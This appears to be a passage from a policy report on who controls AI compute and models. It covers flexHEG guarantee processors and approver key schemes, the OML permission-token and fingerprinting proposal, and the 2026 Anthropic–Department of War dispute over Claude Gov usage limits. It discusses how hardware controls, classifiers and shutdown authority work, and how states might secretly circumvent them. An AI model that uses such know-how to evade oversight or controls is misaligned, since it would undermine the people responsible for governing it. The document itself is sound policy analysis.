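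The June text makes some allowance for such competition. The Secretary could waive the requirements after finding, among other things, that they put an undue burden on US competitiveness and that the supply of foreign chips without such checks had become large enough to cause problems. Washington would therefore have more reason to relax its terms when buyers had alternatives than when they had none.

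A seller's market power does not make its conditions wrong. The only manufacturer of a dangerous chemical may reasonably insist that customers keep it locked up. But the requirement is justified by the danger, not by the customer's agreement to it. Similarly, the United States would have to justify its export rule by showing that the military risk is serious and that the rule reduces it. That argument may well persuade many governments, though not China's.

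The buyer's own government could provide authority that a sales contract can't. If Malaysia passed a law requiring location checks, the law would bind second owners as well as first ones, and Malaysian voters could hold their lawmakers responsible for it. Malaysia could also let inspectors visit when a chip stopped replying. Under the June text, the Commerce Department must be flexible where other countries' privacy and data laws require it, which is a small step in this direction, but those countries get no say in the final rule.

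Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. If the bill covered exported chips, the US government could stop a Malaysian data centre from operating as well as check its location.

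## Who would hold the keys to multinational controls on AI chips?

A Malaysian data centre would face less risk from American licensing if the US government could not withdraw a licence on its own. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips controlled jointly by a group of governments. The most detailed plan is Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEG, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne and two colleagues set out in three linked reports in April 2025. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

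David Dalrymple, one of the four, first imagined a chip that would apply internationally agreed rules entirely by itself. It would never report to anyone, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was, and its rules would prevent later rules from adding surveillance. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* suggested that flexHEG chips could allow "genuinely multilateral control" of the most advanced AI. By 2025 the group thought much of the original idea was out of reach, at least for early versions. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains, a chip cannot observe malicious intent. The enclosures also could not yet be trusted without occasional inspections, which require a register of owners. The group kept the hardware and looked for a wider range of ways to use it.

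### A second processor in the box

FlexHEG adds a "guarantee processor" to the tamper-resistant enclosure around each AI chip. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction.

To measure a training run, each guarantee processor attaches a record to the results its chip sends out, listing how many operations each chip has contributed so far. The counts must be separate because a single running total could count the same operations twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back, a single total would reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. At the end, the processors can use these records to sign a statement that the run stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact total.

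The complete system does not exist yet, although Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that redesigning chips to include the mechanism would take manufacturers one to four years. The new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced work.

### Verification, rules and licences

The same hardware could give governments very different amounts of power, depending on its settings.

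| Use | What the chip does | What governments gain |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Proves claims that its owner chooses to make | Better evidence, but no way to stop the chip |
| Shared ruleset | Refuses any work that breaks the current rules | Control over all owners at once, if enough governments agree |
| Discretionary licences | Waits for permission to run, or to do a particular task | Control over any owner they choose |

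In a verification-only agreement, states promise to follow certain norms and use the chips to prove that they comply. A state that stops providing proof can expect the others to retaliate, probably by abandoning the norms too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that verification gives governments no new power to restrict anyone, because owners always know what they are proving and can refuse. The chip does let owners refuse, but a government could still fine a company that did. Governments would have more reason to pass such a law if proof were cheap and reliable, so verification could indirectly add to their power.

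A shared ruleset takes effect before anything goes wrong. For example, the chips might block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passes a safety test, and no single state could switch the rule off. Because the rule is general, it is poorly suited to singling out one company. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that whoever sets the rules "can also very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips.

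Discretionary licences are the best tool for singling someone out, and their effect depends heavily on how many signatures they need. If any one of five governments can sign, the owner is well protected, but the most lenient government can license a dangerous project. Requiring all five signatures lets any one government stop the chip.

Another option, which the reports call a binding commitment, comes closest to ordinary consent. An owner locks a rule into its own chips for a fixed period, say a year, and proves to others that it has. Rival states could each make the same commitment and renew it well before it expired, so any state planning to leave would give the others some warning. No outside body would set the rules. The commitment would still not be fully voluntary for a company whose government ordered it to take part.

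### How the approvers would change the rules

Aarne and Petrie give most of their attention to shared rulesets when they discuss who should hold the keys. In their basic scheme, control belongs to a small group of "approvers", major states or blocs that must sign before the rules can change. The factory loads the approvers' public keys into every guarantee processor. After that the scheme works as follows:

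1. A new set of rules takes effect only if every approver signs it.
2. Each set has an expiry date, perhaps three months away. A chip that reaches that date without an update locks down.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

Without the expiry date, owners would have little reason to install stricter rules. A state might quietly delay an update until its rivals had installed theirs, and for a while it alone could do what the new rules forbade. Without the extension, a single approver could stop the world's AI chips by refusing to sign anything.

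When every approver must sign each update, nobody can change the rules again if one approver's key is destroyed. Even the lost key can't be replaced, because changing the list of approvers is itself an update. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys that issue licences in several distant places, and the same precaution would make sense for the approvers' keys. Backups would not help if a new regime took control of an approver's key in a coup, because the chips would still accept signatures made with that key.

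### Three approvers

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union. Any one of them can veto a change to the rules. What happens after a veto depends on how many signatures an extension needs.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can keep the current rules running | Who can let them lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one approver | All three together |
| 2 | Any two | Any two |
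| 3 | All three together | Any one |

If one approver's signature is enough to extend the rules, a shutdown is very unlikely but cheating is easier. The approvers might all sign stricter rules after a dangerous discovery, and one might then secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres. Its chips could not detect that the new rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and would not sign two documents with conflicting dates. They leave the details to future research.

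If an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, any two can refuse it and shut down the third's chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that the two could use this threat to make demands of the third. Carrying out the threat would also lock their own chips, but an approver would lose less if it still had plenty of older chips without the mechanism or had secretly learned to defeat it.

The two approvers might also be able to stop only the third approver's chips. They could sign an extension, install it on their own chips and not give the third approver a copy. This would work because the chips check whether the signatures are valid, not whether everyone has received the file. A single leaked copy would restart the third approver's chips, but a better protection would be to make all chips reject any extension that had not appeared in a public log. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends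 tamper-evident logs of every licence and enforcement action, though mainly so that auditors can review them.

Aarne and Petrie also see possible benefits in these powers. An approver that can hold up the system could use its leverage to demand better safety or a fairer share of AI's benefits. They consider accepting a veto over the whole industry, on the grounds that AI development could affect all of humanity and should have the consent of all major stakeholders. But this is a better argument for consulting everyone than for giving three governments a veto, because people in Nigeria and Indonesia would face the same risks.

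### Votes instead of vetoes

The main alternative is a vote among a larger number of states, with new rules needing k of n votes. Some states could have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie say that a major state would want at least n − k votes so that it could block new rules alone, but it would need n − k + 1. For example, if a change needs seven of ten votes, a state with three votes cannot stop the other seven from passing it, so it needs four.

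That one vote could matter a great deal to the state concerned. Aarne and Petrie describe a majority slowing down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would lead back to a system of approvers. A state unsure whether it would be in the majority might still prefer voting, since a supermajority could restrain a country that was becoming too powerful.

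A system could also combine the two methods. Petrie and Aarne suggest in their technical report that a small majority might adjust a number, such as a computing limit, within a range fixed in advance, while a change to the whole system would need a supermajority. The approvers could then raise the limit quickly as technology improved, without reopening the agreement.

### Limits on what the approvers can do

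Consensus is the main safeguard in the basic scheme, because a rule that serves only one approver's politics will not get the others' signatures. But it lets the approver least worried about a risk decide how strict the rules are. Each additional approver slows agreement and makes it more likely that one of them will be very relaxed about the risk. Consensus also doesn't protect outsiders when the approvers' interests coincide. Three governments that all wanted to keep newcomers out of advanced AI, for example, could easily agree to do so.

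A second safeguard would protect owners from the approvers. When the current rules expired, a chip would fall back to a guaranteed minimum of computing instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this minimum to a bill of rights. For example, a small group of chips with a slow outside connection might always be allowed to run anything. Approvers could also permanently allow certain tasks, such as running a particular model they had judged safe. A hospital that relied on that model could then keep using it through any dispute.

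This would limit government power and make the three-approver threat much less frightening. But the permission has to be permanent to work, which makes it hard to repair. If somebody found a way to link hundreds of "small" groups into one large computer, the approvers could not close the loophole without the owners' cooperation. Petrie and Aarne add that the minimum is difficult to set, because it must be large enough to protect people without weakening the controls. They expect early versions of the technology to lack the feature. They also doubt it would satisfy a major state, which would still be unable to develop the most advanced AI.

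The approvers could also adopt rules about future rules. The most useful one would forbid any rule that gave a particular state an unfair advantage, but Aarne and Petrie concede that this is hard to define in precise technical terms. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would hurt a country that was about to exceed it and help one that was years behind, even though the limit is the same for everyone. A program that can compare a number with the limit still can't decide whether the limit is fair without a definition of fairness, and the states would be arguing about that definition.

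A simpler way to limit future rule changes is a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter. Engineers could get nearly the same result by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Owners would then know the strictest rules they could ever face. But the approvers could not respond to a newly discovered danger or force anyone to fix a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit the aftermath of a serious AI accident, when governments could start with very strict rules and relax them as they learned more.

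Most of these safeguards need the approvers' cooperation at the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that even if engineers found a way to restrict future rules, there would be little guarantee that the people in charge would use it to limit themselves.

### Who chose the approvers?

Aarne and Petrie assume that the approvers would be states or blocs "with significant negotiating leverage". They add that some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. This is plausible because an agreement without the main chip-producing countries would achieve little. But although leverage would force others to bargain with these states, it would not give the states a right to make rules for countries that had no part in the bargain.

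Other proposals don't settle who would hold the keys, or they favour those already in control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that "an international authority" could update the chips remotely. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues would have a governance body set the computing limits, certify the hardware and oversee firmware updates. They usefully separate setting the rules from enforcing them and checking compliance, but say only that the body could be international or consist of "trusted multilateral actors". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would begin by preserving the leverage of the United States and its allies. Countries that stayed out would not get the most advanced chips.

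Smaller states start with very little leverage. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the chips AI needs. Gomes warns that without institutions of their own, poorer countries will end up with a system they "can use but cannot govern".

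Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. This would be much better for them than having no signature, because the group could veto a rule that harmed all its members. It would give less protection to a member with unusual interests. If 100 countries shared one signature and decided by majority, 51 of them could approve a rule that badly damaged the other 49. The United States, with its own signature, could veto a rule it only mildly disliked. The group would also need to decide whether India and Fiji should have equal votes.

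Gomes would give poorer countries a share in running the system as well as writing its rules. Regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would check compliance, settle disputes and adapt standards to local law. Rules would lapse unless the responsible bodies renewed them. Civil society groups would have formal seats and could challenge decisions before independent reviewers. These measures would help people contest how others used the keys, but the regional bodies would still depend on the approvers for the rules they applied.

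A treaty could give the approvers a better claim to authority than leverage does. Five states have a veto in the UN Security Council largely because they were on the winning side in 1945, but other members accepted the arrangement when they ratified the UN Charter. Smaller states could likewise accept the approvers' role by ratifying an AI agreement. Their consent would count for less if states that refused lost access to advanced chips, as they would under the Secure Chips Agreement.

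States would also differ in how easily they could leave. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own chips could gradually withdraw by producing them without the mechanism. A country that imports its chips could not do that. They also suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc could produce advanced chips alone, which would make leaving harder for powerful states as well. That would treat states more equally, but none of them could easily leave if the system became unjust.

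### Would the major powers keep their promises?

One common objection to any international agreement on AI is that somebody will cheat. Aarne and Petrie answer with a simple model of two rival states or blocs. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. A state that cheats restarts the AI race, and three numbers determine whether this is worthwhile:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race.
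- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the state that cheats first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. Cooperation therefore holds as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe might be 10%. The product of the first two terms is then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 1/1.35, or about 74%. They give this figure correctly in their appendix, but they write in the main text that the agreement would hold if that chance were as high as 75%. At 75%, the product is 1.35 × 0.75 = 1.0125, which is slightly above the break-even value of 1.

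A larger error affects the case where the danger alone is enough to prevent cheating. Even a state that was certain to win would keep the agreement if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) were below 1, that is, if P(doom) were greater than 1 − 1/U(W). If winning is worth 1.5, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed one third. The appendix instead gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which would be two thirds. The two formulas agree only when winning is worth 2, and above that the appendix's version is too optimistic. If winning is worth 3 and the chance of catastrophe is 40%, it implies that no state would cheat, but a state certain to win would expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from cheating, which is above 1.

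Neither mistake undermines the general idea that fear of a disastrous race can hold an agreement together. The assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe matters more. Suppose losing to a rival is worth 0.3 and a cheater has a 70% chance of winning. With the other numbers unchanged, cheating is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.026, so cheating is the better choice. If losing is worth zero, cheating is worth only 0.945 and the agreement holds. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that this makes cheating more tempting.

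The model also helps compare using the hardware only to verify an agreement with using it to enforce a shared ruleset. Under a verification-only agreement, a state that detects cheating can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips, so the cheater gains only a small lead. However, both sides might then rush into everything they had given up. Under a shared ruleset, a state that secretly found a way around the controls would escape them while its rivals' chips remained restricted. If that state was an approver, it could then veto the repair. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, and that the risk of such a one-sided failure might lead major states to reject a ruleset.

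Even if the product were far below 1, this would show only that two powers had good reasons to keep their agreement. The model has no term for anyone else. The two could agree to keep every other country out of advanced AI, and if that left their own gains and risks unchanged, the agreement would be as stable as a fair one. Two companies can maintain a price-fixing deal for years because each fears a price war, but their customers are still entitled to object. Stability has some moral importance, since an agreement that collapses protects nobody, but the right to set rules for the excluded countries would need another basis.

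### Vipra's case against controls in chips

Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher then at the Brazilian law school FGV Direito Rio, argued against the whole approach a year before the flexHEG reports appeared. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (Vipra, 2024) responds mainly to proposals that the United States require such controls as a condition of exporting chips, but some of its objections apply equally to a system run by many countries.

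One is function creep, in which a tool spreads beyond its original purpose. Vipra's example is facial recognition, which police may introduce to find missing children and later use for mass surveillance. Updatable chips are especially open to this because approvers can use the same feature to fix a flaw or add a new restriction. Aarne and Petrie would confine enforcement to specialised AI chips, keep it off personal devices and limit agreements to genuine threats to international security. They suggest that countries write these limits into their laws or constitutions. That could work well where courts are independent, but a government that controls its courts could ignore them.

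Vipra also objects to American dominance. Since all the most advanced AI chips rely on American technology at some stage, the US government can impose conditions on manufacturers anywhere in the world. Vipra expects these conditions to protect American companies from competition, whatever their stated purpose, and to place arbitrary limits on the AI that commercial and academic researchers can train. A system that also needed Chinese and European signatures would directly address the worry about a single dominant country, but it would not help a start-up in Kenya if all the approvers wanted to protect their own companies.

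The objection about trust is the hardest for flexHEG to answer. Supporters of hardware controls often say that reliable verification would let rivals make new agreements. Vipra, citing research on international relations, replies that states need trust before they will make such agreements. Other countries could not rule out that the United States was also producing unmonitored chips for itself or hiding a backdoor in the ones it sold.

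Aarne and Petrie consider ways to reduce the trust required. Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors from rival states could watch the factories, and laboratories could take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the laboratories would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one.

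These are good protections against a dishonest manufacturer, but states would first have to let rivals' inspectors into some of their most secret factories. Vipra is right that hardware alone cannot make them willing to do that. But verification and trust can grow together if the first steps are small, and starting may not take much trust. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, during the Cold War, and each relied partly on its own satellites to check the other's compliance.

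Aarne and Petrie's general reply is that governments will impose oversight anyway if they come to believe that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology. They note that the United States already monitors and restricts chip exports heavily. FlexHEG could make that oversight more private, more open to scrutiny and more multilateral.

This is a strong argument against leaving the field to purely national controls. A data centre that must prove something to a foreign government is better off revealing one agreed fact than handing over its records, and better off under several governments' rules than one government's whim. But showing that a system is better than the alternative does not establish anyone's right to impose it. The prediction may also help bring about the outcome it describes, because governments will find far-reaching controls more tempting once the hardware exists. Vipra therefore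 urges policymakers and civil society to resist before that happens.

The two sides disagree more about enforcement than about verification. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written by the designers, concludes that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original idea is probably to use the chips only for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and never to force an update. Nobody would then hold a key that could shut down another country's data centres. Vipra's worry about surveillance would remain, since a government could still order its own companies to prove whatever it wanted to know.

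## Who decides how an AI model is used when limits are built in?

Developers can also limit how the AI models that run on the chips are used, by training a model to refuse certain requests, running a filter alongside it, or writing the limit into the customer's contract. In 2026 two American AI companies combined these methods differently in their dealings with the US military, and one of them ended up in court. A 2024 research proposal would go further by making a model nearly useless to anyone without its owner's permission.

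### Models that need permission

Companies usually distribute AI models in one of two ways. Some keep the model on their own servers, so customers have to send them their data. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and then have little control over what people do with it. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose a third way, which they call "open, monetizable and loyal". The group comes from the Sentient Foundation and three universities. It wants people to be able to run a model on their own computers, but only with the owner's approval for each use:

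1. The user's computer derives a short code from the prompt and sends it to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, the owner's secret key turns the code into a permission token that is valid for that prompt only.
3. The user runs the model on the prompt and the token together.

Let M(x) be the original model's answer to a prompt x, M′(x, p) the released version's answer with token p, and d a measure of how much two answers differ. The design requires

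d(M′(x, p), M(x)) ≤ ε<sub>1</sub> with a valid token, and

d(M′(x, p), M(x)) > ε<sub>2</sub> without one,

where ε<sub>2</sub> is larger than ε<sub>1</sub>. If the prompt were a 100-question test and d counted the answers that differed, an owner might allow one difference with a token and want more than 40 without.

A check that limits who can use a model has to be so mixed up with the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model, because anyone with the code and the weights could delete a simple check placed in front. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if an ideal method of scrambling programs exists, but they expect a full version to take years of research. They also prove that a customer who collects enough authorised answers can train a copy, so an owner who sells too many answers has in effect sold the model. The number of answers that suffices grows with 1/ε²,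 where ε is the error the customer will tolerate, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers.

The version that was built, OML 1.0, uses fingerprints instead. The owner trains the model to give unusual responses to a set of secret prompts, then tries those prompts on a service suspected of running the model without permission. If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of giving each response, five independent matches would occur by accident about once in 10¹⁵ tries. A company that offers the model to the public could put down a deposit and lose it if caught running the model without permission. The fingerprinting code has been public since 2024, and *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) cites it.

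Fingerprints detect unauthorised use only after it happens. They also cannot detect someone who runs the model at home and never lets it answer the owner's prompts. Cheng and colleagues define loyalty as enforcement before the model produces an answer, so by their definition OML 1.0 is not loyal, although it can help an owner get paid.

### Loyal to whom?

A fully loyal model would enforce "owner-defined policies", which in practice means it would obey whoever held the secret key. If the developer sold the key, the model would enforce the buyer's policies, even for users who had chosen it because they trusted the developer. If thousands of contributors owned the model jointly, they would have to decide how to vote on its policies and would face the same difficulties as token votes on blockchains.

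The user's interests and the owner's can also conflict. Cheng and colleagues want hospitals to run diagnostic models without revealing patients' records, so the code that the hospital sends could be a commitment, which hides the prompt. An owner who sees only a commitment can decide who gets answers and how many, but cannot tell a question about a tumour from one about a nerve agent. To refuse dangerous questions, the owner would have to read the prompts or rely on the model's own training.

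The protocol gives the public no say in how the model is used unless a law governs the owner's decisions. An owner could refuse permission to a journalist investigating the company, and a model that enforced the refusal would be working as designed. As with chips, people have to write the policy before a machine can enforce it.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) used a version called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

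The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed evidence. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it did not, the Department would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

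Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Department made its formal determination on 3 March and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March the Department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close".

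The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Department had it, although Michael had warned in his memorandum justifying the label that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts either. The monitoring software in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The two restrictions were purely contractual, and if the Department had broken them, Anthropic might never have found out.

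Claude's training set a separate limit. Anthropic trains its models to follow certain principles and to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons. These refusals work without anyone at the company watching. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic could change what Claude refused by training a new version, which the Department would test before using.

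### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argues that these limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's because it runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, including classifiers that sort requests or answers into permitted and prohibited. OpenAI staff with security clearances also take part.

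| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic does not control | In the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
| What holds the limits in place | A contract for the two disputed uses, and training for some others | A contract, training, classifiers and OpenAI staff |
| Who can change the contract | Both sides together | Both sides together |
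| Who can change the technical limits | Anthropic, by training a new version that the Department tests | OpenAI, which can update its classifiers |

OpenAI therefore kept much more technical control than Anthropic had, but it accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused, letting the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract's clause on weapons is narrower than the red line, because it forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

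OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this most clearly for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. The clause on human control gives no date, and a Department lawyer could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. That restriction probably rules out a drone that has lost contact with its base, but a drone with a working data link could still receive its targets from a model in a data centre.

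On 2 March the two sides amended the contract to prohibit intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. These changes are improvements, but the surveillance ban depends on intention. A classifier can detect a request to match names with phone locations more easily than it can determine the analyst's purpose.

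OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It also opposed the label on Anthropic and asked the Department to offer every AI company the same terms.

### What the courts have decided

The Department had used two laws against Anthropic, so two courts reviewed its decision. On 27 August 2026 the District Court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The law it considered, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The court found that Anthropic did not fit that description, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising the Department in public.

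A second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. Congress gave challenges under that law to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. It found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

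The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic told the court that it had no kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot use models that stay "trapped in amber".

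The two courts' findings about the technology are compatible. Anthropic can't alter the Claude that the Department already has, but it can decide how the next version behaves. The same is true of every company that trains models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On the appeals court's reading, OpenAI's classifiers could also count as a supply chain risk, since OpenAI can update them to block a request. If most AI suppliers fit the definition, the Secretary has a wide choice of whom to exclude, even though the 2018 law requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

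Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law was aimed at deceptive acts of subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it refused the Secretary's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the congressional record points to threats other than the one the majority found in the law.

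On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, before the court had decided, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, the 2018 exclusion stands, but the 2010 one does not.

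A win might come too late to have much effect on the Department's choice of supplier. By September, 90% of its classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

### Three claims to set the limit

Anthropic gave two reasons for its restrictions. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and it believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A manufacturer is well placed to make the first argument because it has tested the product. The second is a political judgement, on which an AI company has no more authority than anyone else.

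But a company does not need public authority to decline a sale. Drug makers have refused to supply American prisons with drugs for executions, which are lawful in many states. Anthropic also offered to help the Department move to another supplier, which makes it harder to argue that the company was coercing the military. The company's case weakens as alternatives disappear. If only one firm could supply a capability that the country needed, its terms of service would work much like legislation.

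Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should decide such matters rather than "unelected tech executives". Despite the insult, he has a good argument, because soldiers should not have to wonder whether a supplier approves of their mission. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Amodei later told the Department that the company had no objection to that use, and Anthropic said publicly that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

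The president's authority over the armed forces supports choosing a supplier that accepts the Department's terms, and the California court agreed that the Department could make that choice. That authority doesn't by itself support forbidding a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. The court held that Hegseth's announcement went beyond any power Congress had given him.

Congress has the best claim to set the underlying limits. A statute on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind the Department whichever model it used, whereas a company's contract binds the Department only while it buys from that company. What "all lawful uses" permits also depends on Congress, because gaps in the law allow more uses. Amodei argued that surveillance law has such a gap. Unlike Amodei, members of Congress answer to voters for leaving it open. Still, a company that sees a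 gap can reasonably decline to help anyone use it until Congress acts.

Courts can stop officials from going beyond the law, as the California ruling did in part, but they cannot write a surveillance law that Congress has not passed. They are also cautious in wartime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court gave great weight to the risk of judges managing how the Department obtained AI during an active conflict when it refused in April to suspend the exclusion.

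### What a perfect safeguard would settle

Better technology could have removed some of the mistrust. With a safeguard that never failed, Anthropic would not have had to trust the Department to keep to limits when the company could not check compliance. The Department could have confirmed that it was running the model it had tested, and that the model would refuse only what the two sides had agreed.

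Even when limits are built into a model, people still have to agree on what it should refuse. Suppose an analyst buys location records for 10,000 phones to find one foreign agent, and 9,000 of the phones belong to Americans. Some people would call that mass surveillance and others a search for a spy. A safeguard can apply either definition without error. The dispute over weapons is different, because it depends partly on how often the model mistakes a civilian for a soldier. Tests can measure that, but somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

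A perfect safeguard would intensify the dispute over who sets the limit. Under the old contract, a commander who believed that hundreds of lives were at stake could have broken the terms and answered for it afterwards. A model that could not break the limit would leave the commander no such choice. Engineers could add a way to grant exceptions, but someone would have to decide when to grant them. If that person worked for the company, the company would actually have the veto that Hegseth complained about. If that person worked for the Department, the limit would restrain the Department only as much as the Department wanted. A judge could decide instead, as with some wiretaps, but Congress would have to create that role.

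### Who is authorised to stop a model?

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). This is sensible advice for a company that runs its own models. A login system can check whether a user is on the list of people allowed to stop the model, but what entitles someone to be on that list depends on the setting.

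In a company, authority passes from the owners to staff through the board and managers. A written policy can authorise a night-shift engineer to stop a model even if the head of sales objects. The company has to update the list of authorised people as staff change, since an engineer dismissed on Friday may still have a working password on Saturday. It also has to protect people who use this power in good faith, or they will be reluctant to interrupt a profitable task.

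The contract between a company and its customer should settle who decides how the model is used. With Claude Gov, the Department and its contractors could stop the model, but Anthropic could not. OpenAI runs the safety software, so its staff can presumably block a request, and it can end the contract if the Department breaks the terms. But the wording OpenAI has published leaves unclear whether one of its engineers may halt a military task while the two sides dispute whether the task is allowed.

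A government official needs legal power to act, and that power has limits. Under the 2018 law, the Secretary of War must make a written finding before removing Claude from the Department's systems, normally after giving the supplier notice and a chance to respond. The supplier can go to court. The law does not let the Secretary switch Claude off for everybody else.

The events of 27 February show how easily a government can stop people from using a model without having the authority to do so. Within hours of the president's post, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles staffing for the federal government, blocked its employees' access to Claude. The block took effect immediately, but six months later the California court ruled that the order behind it was unlawful.

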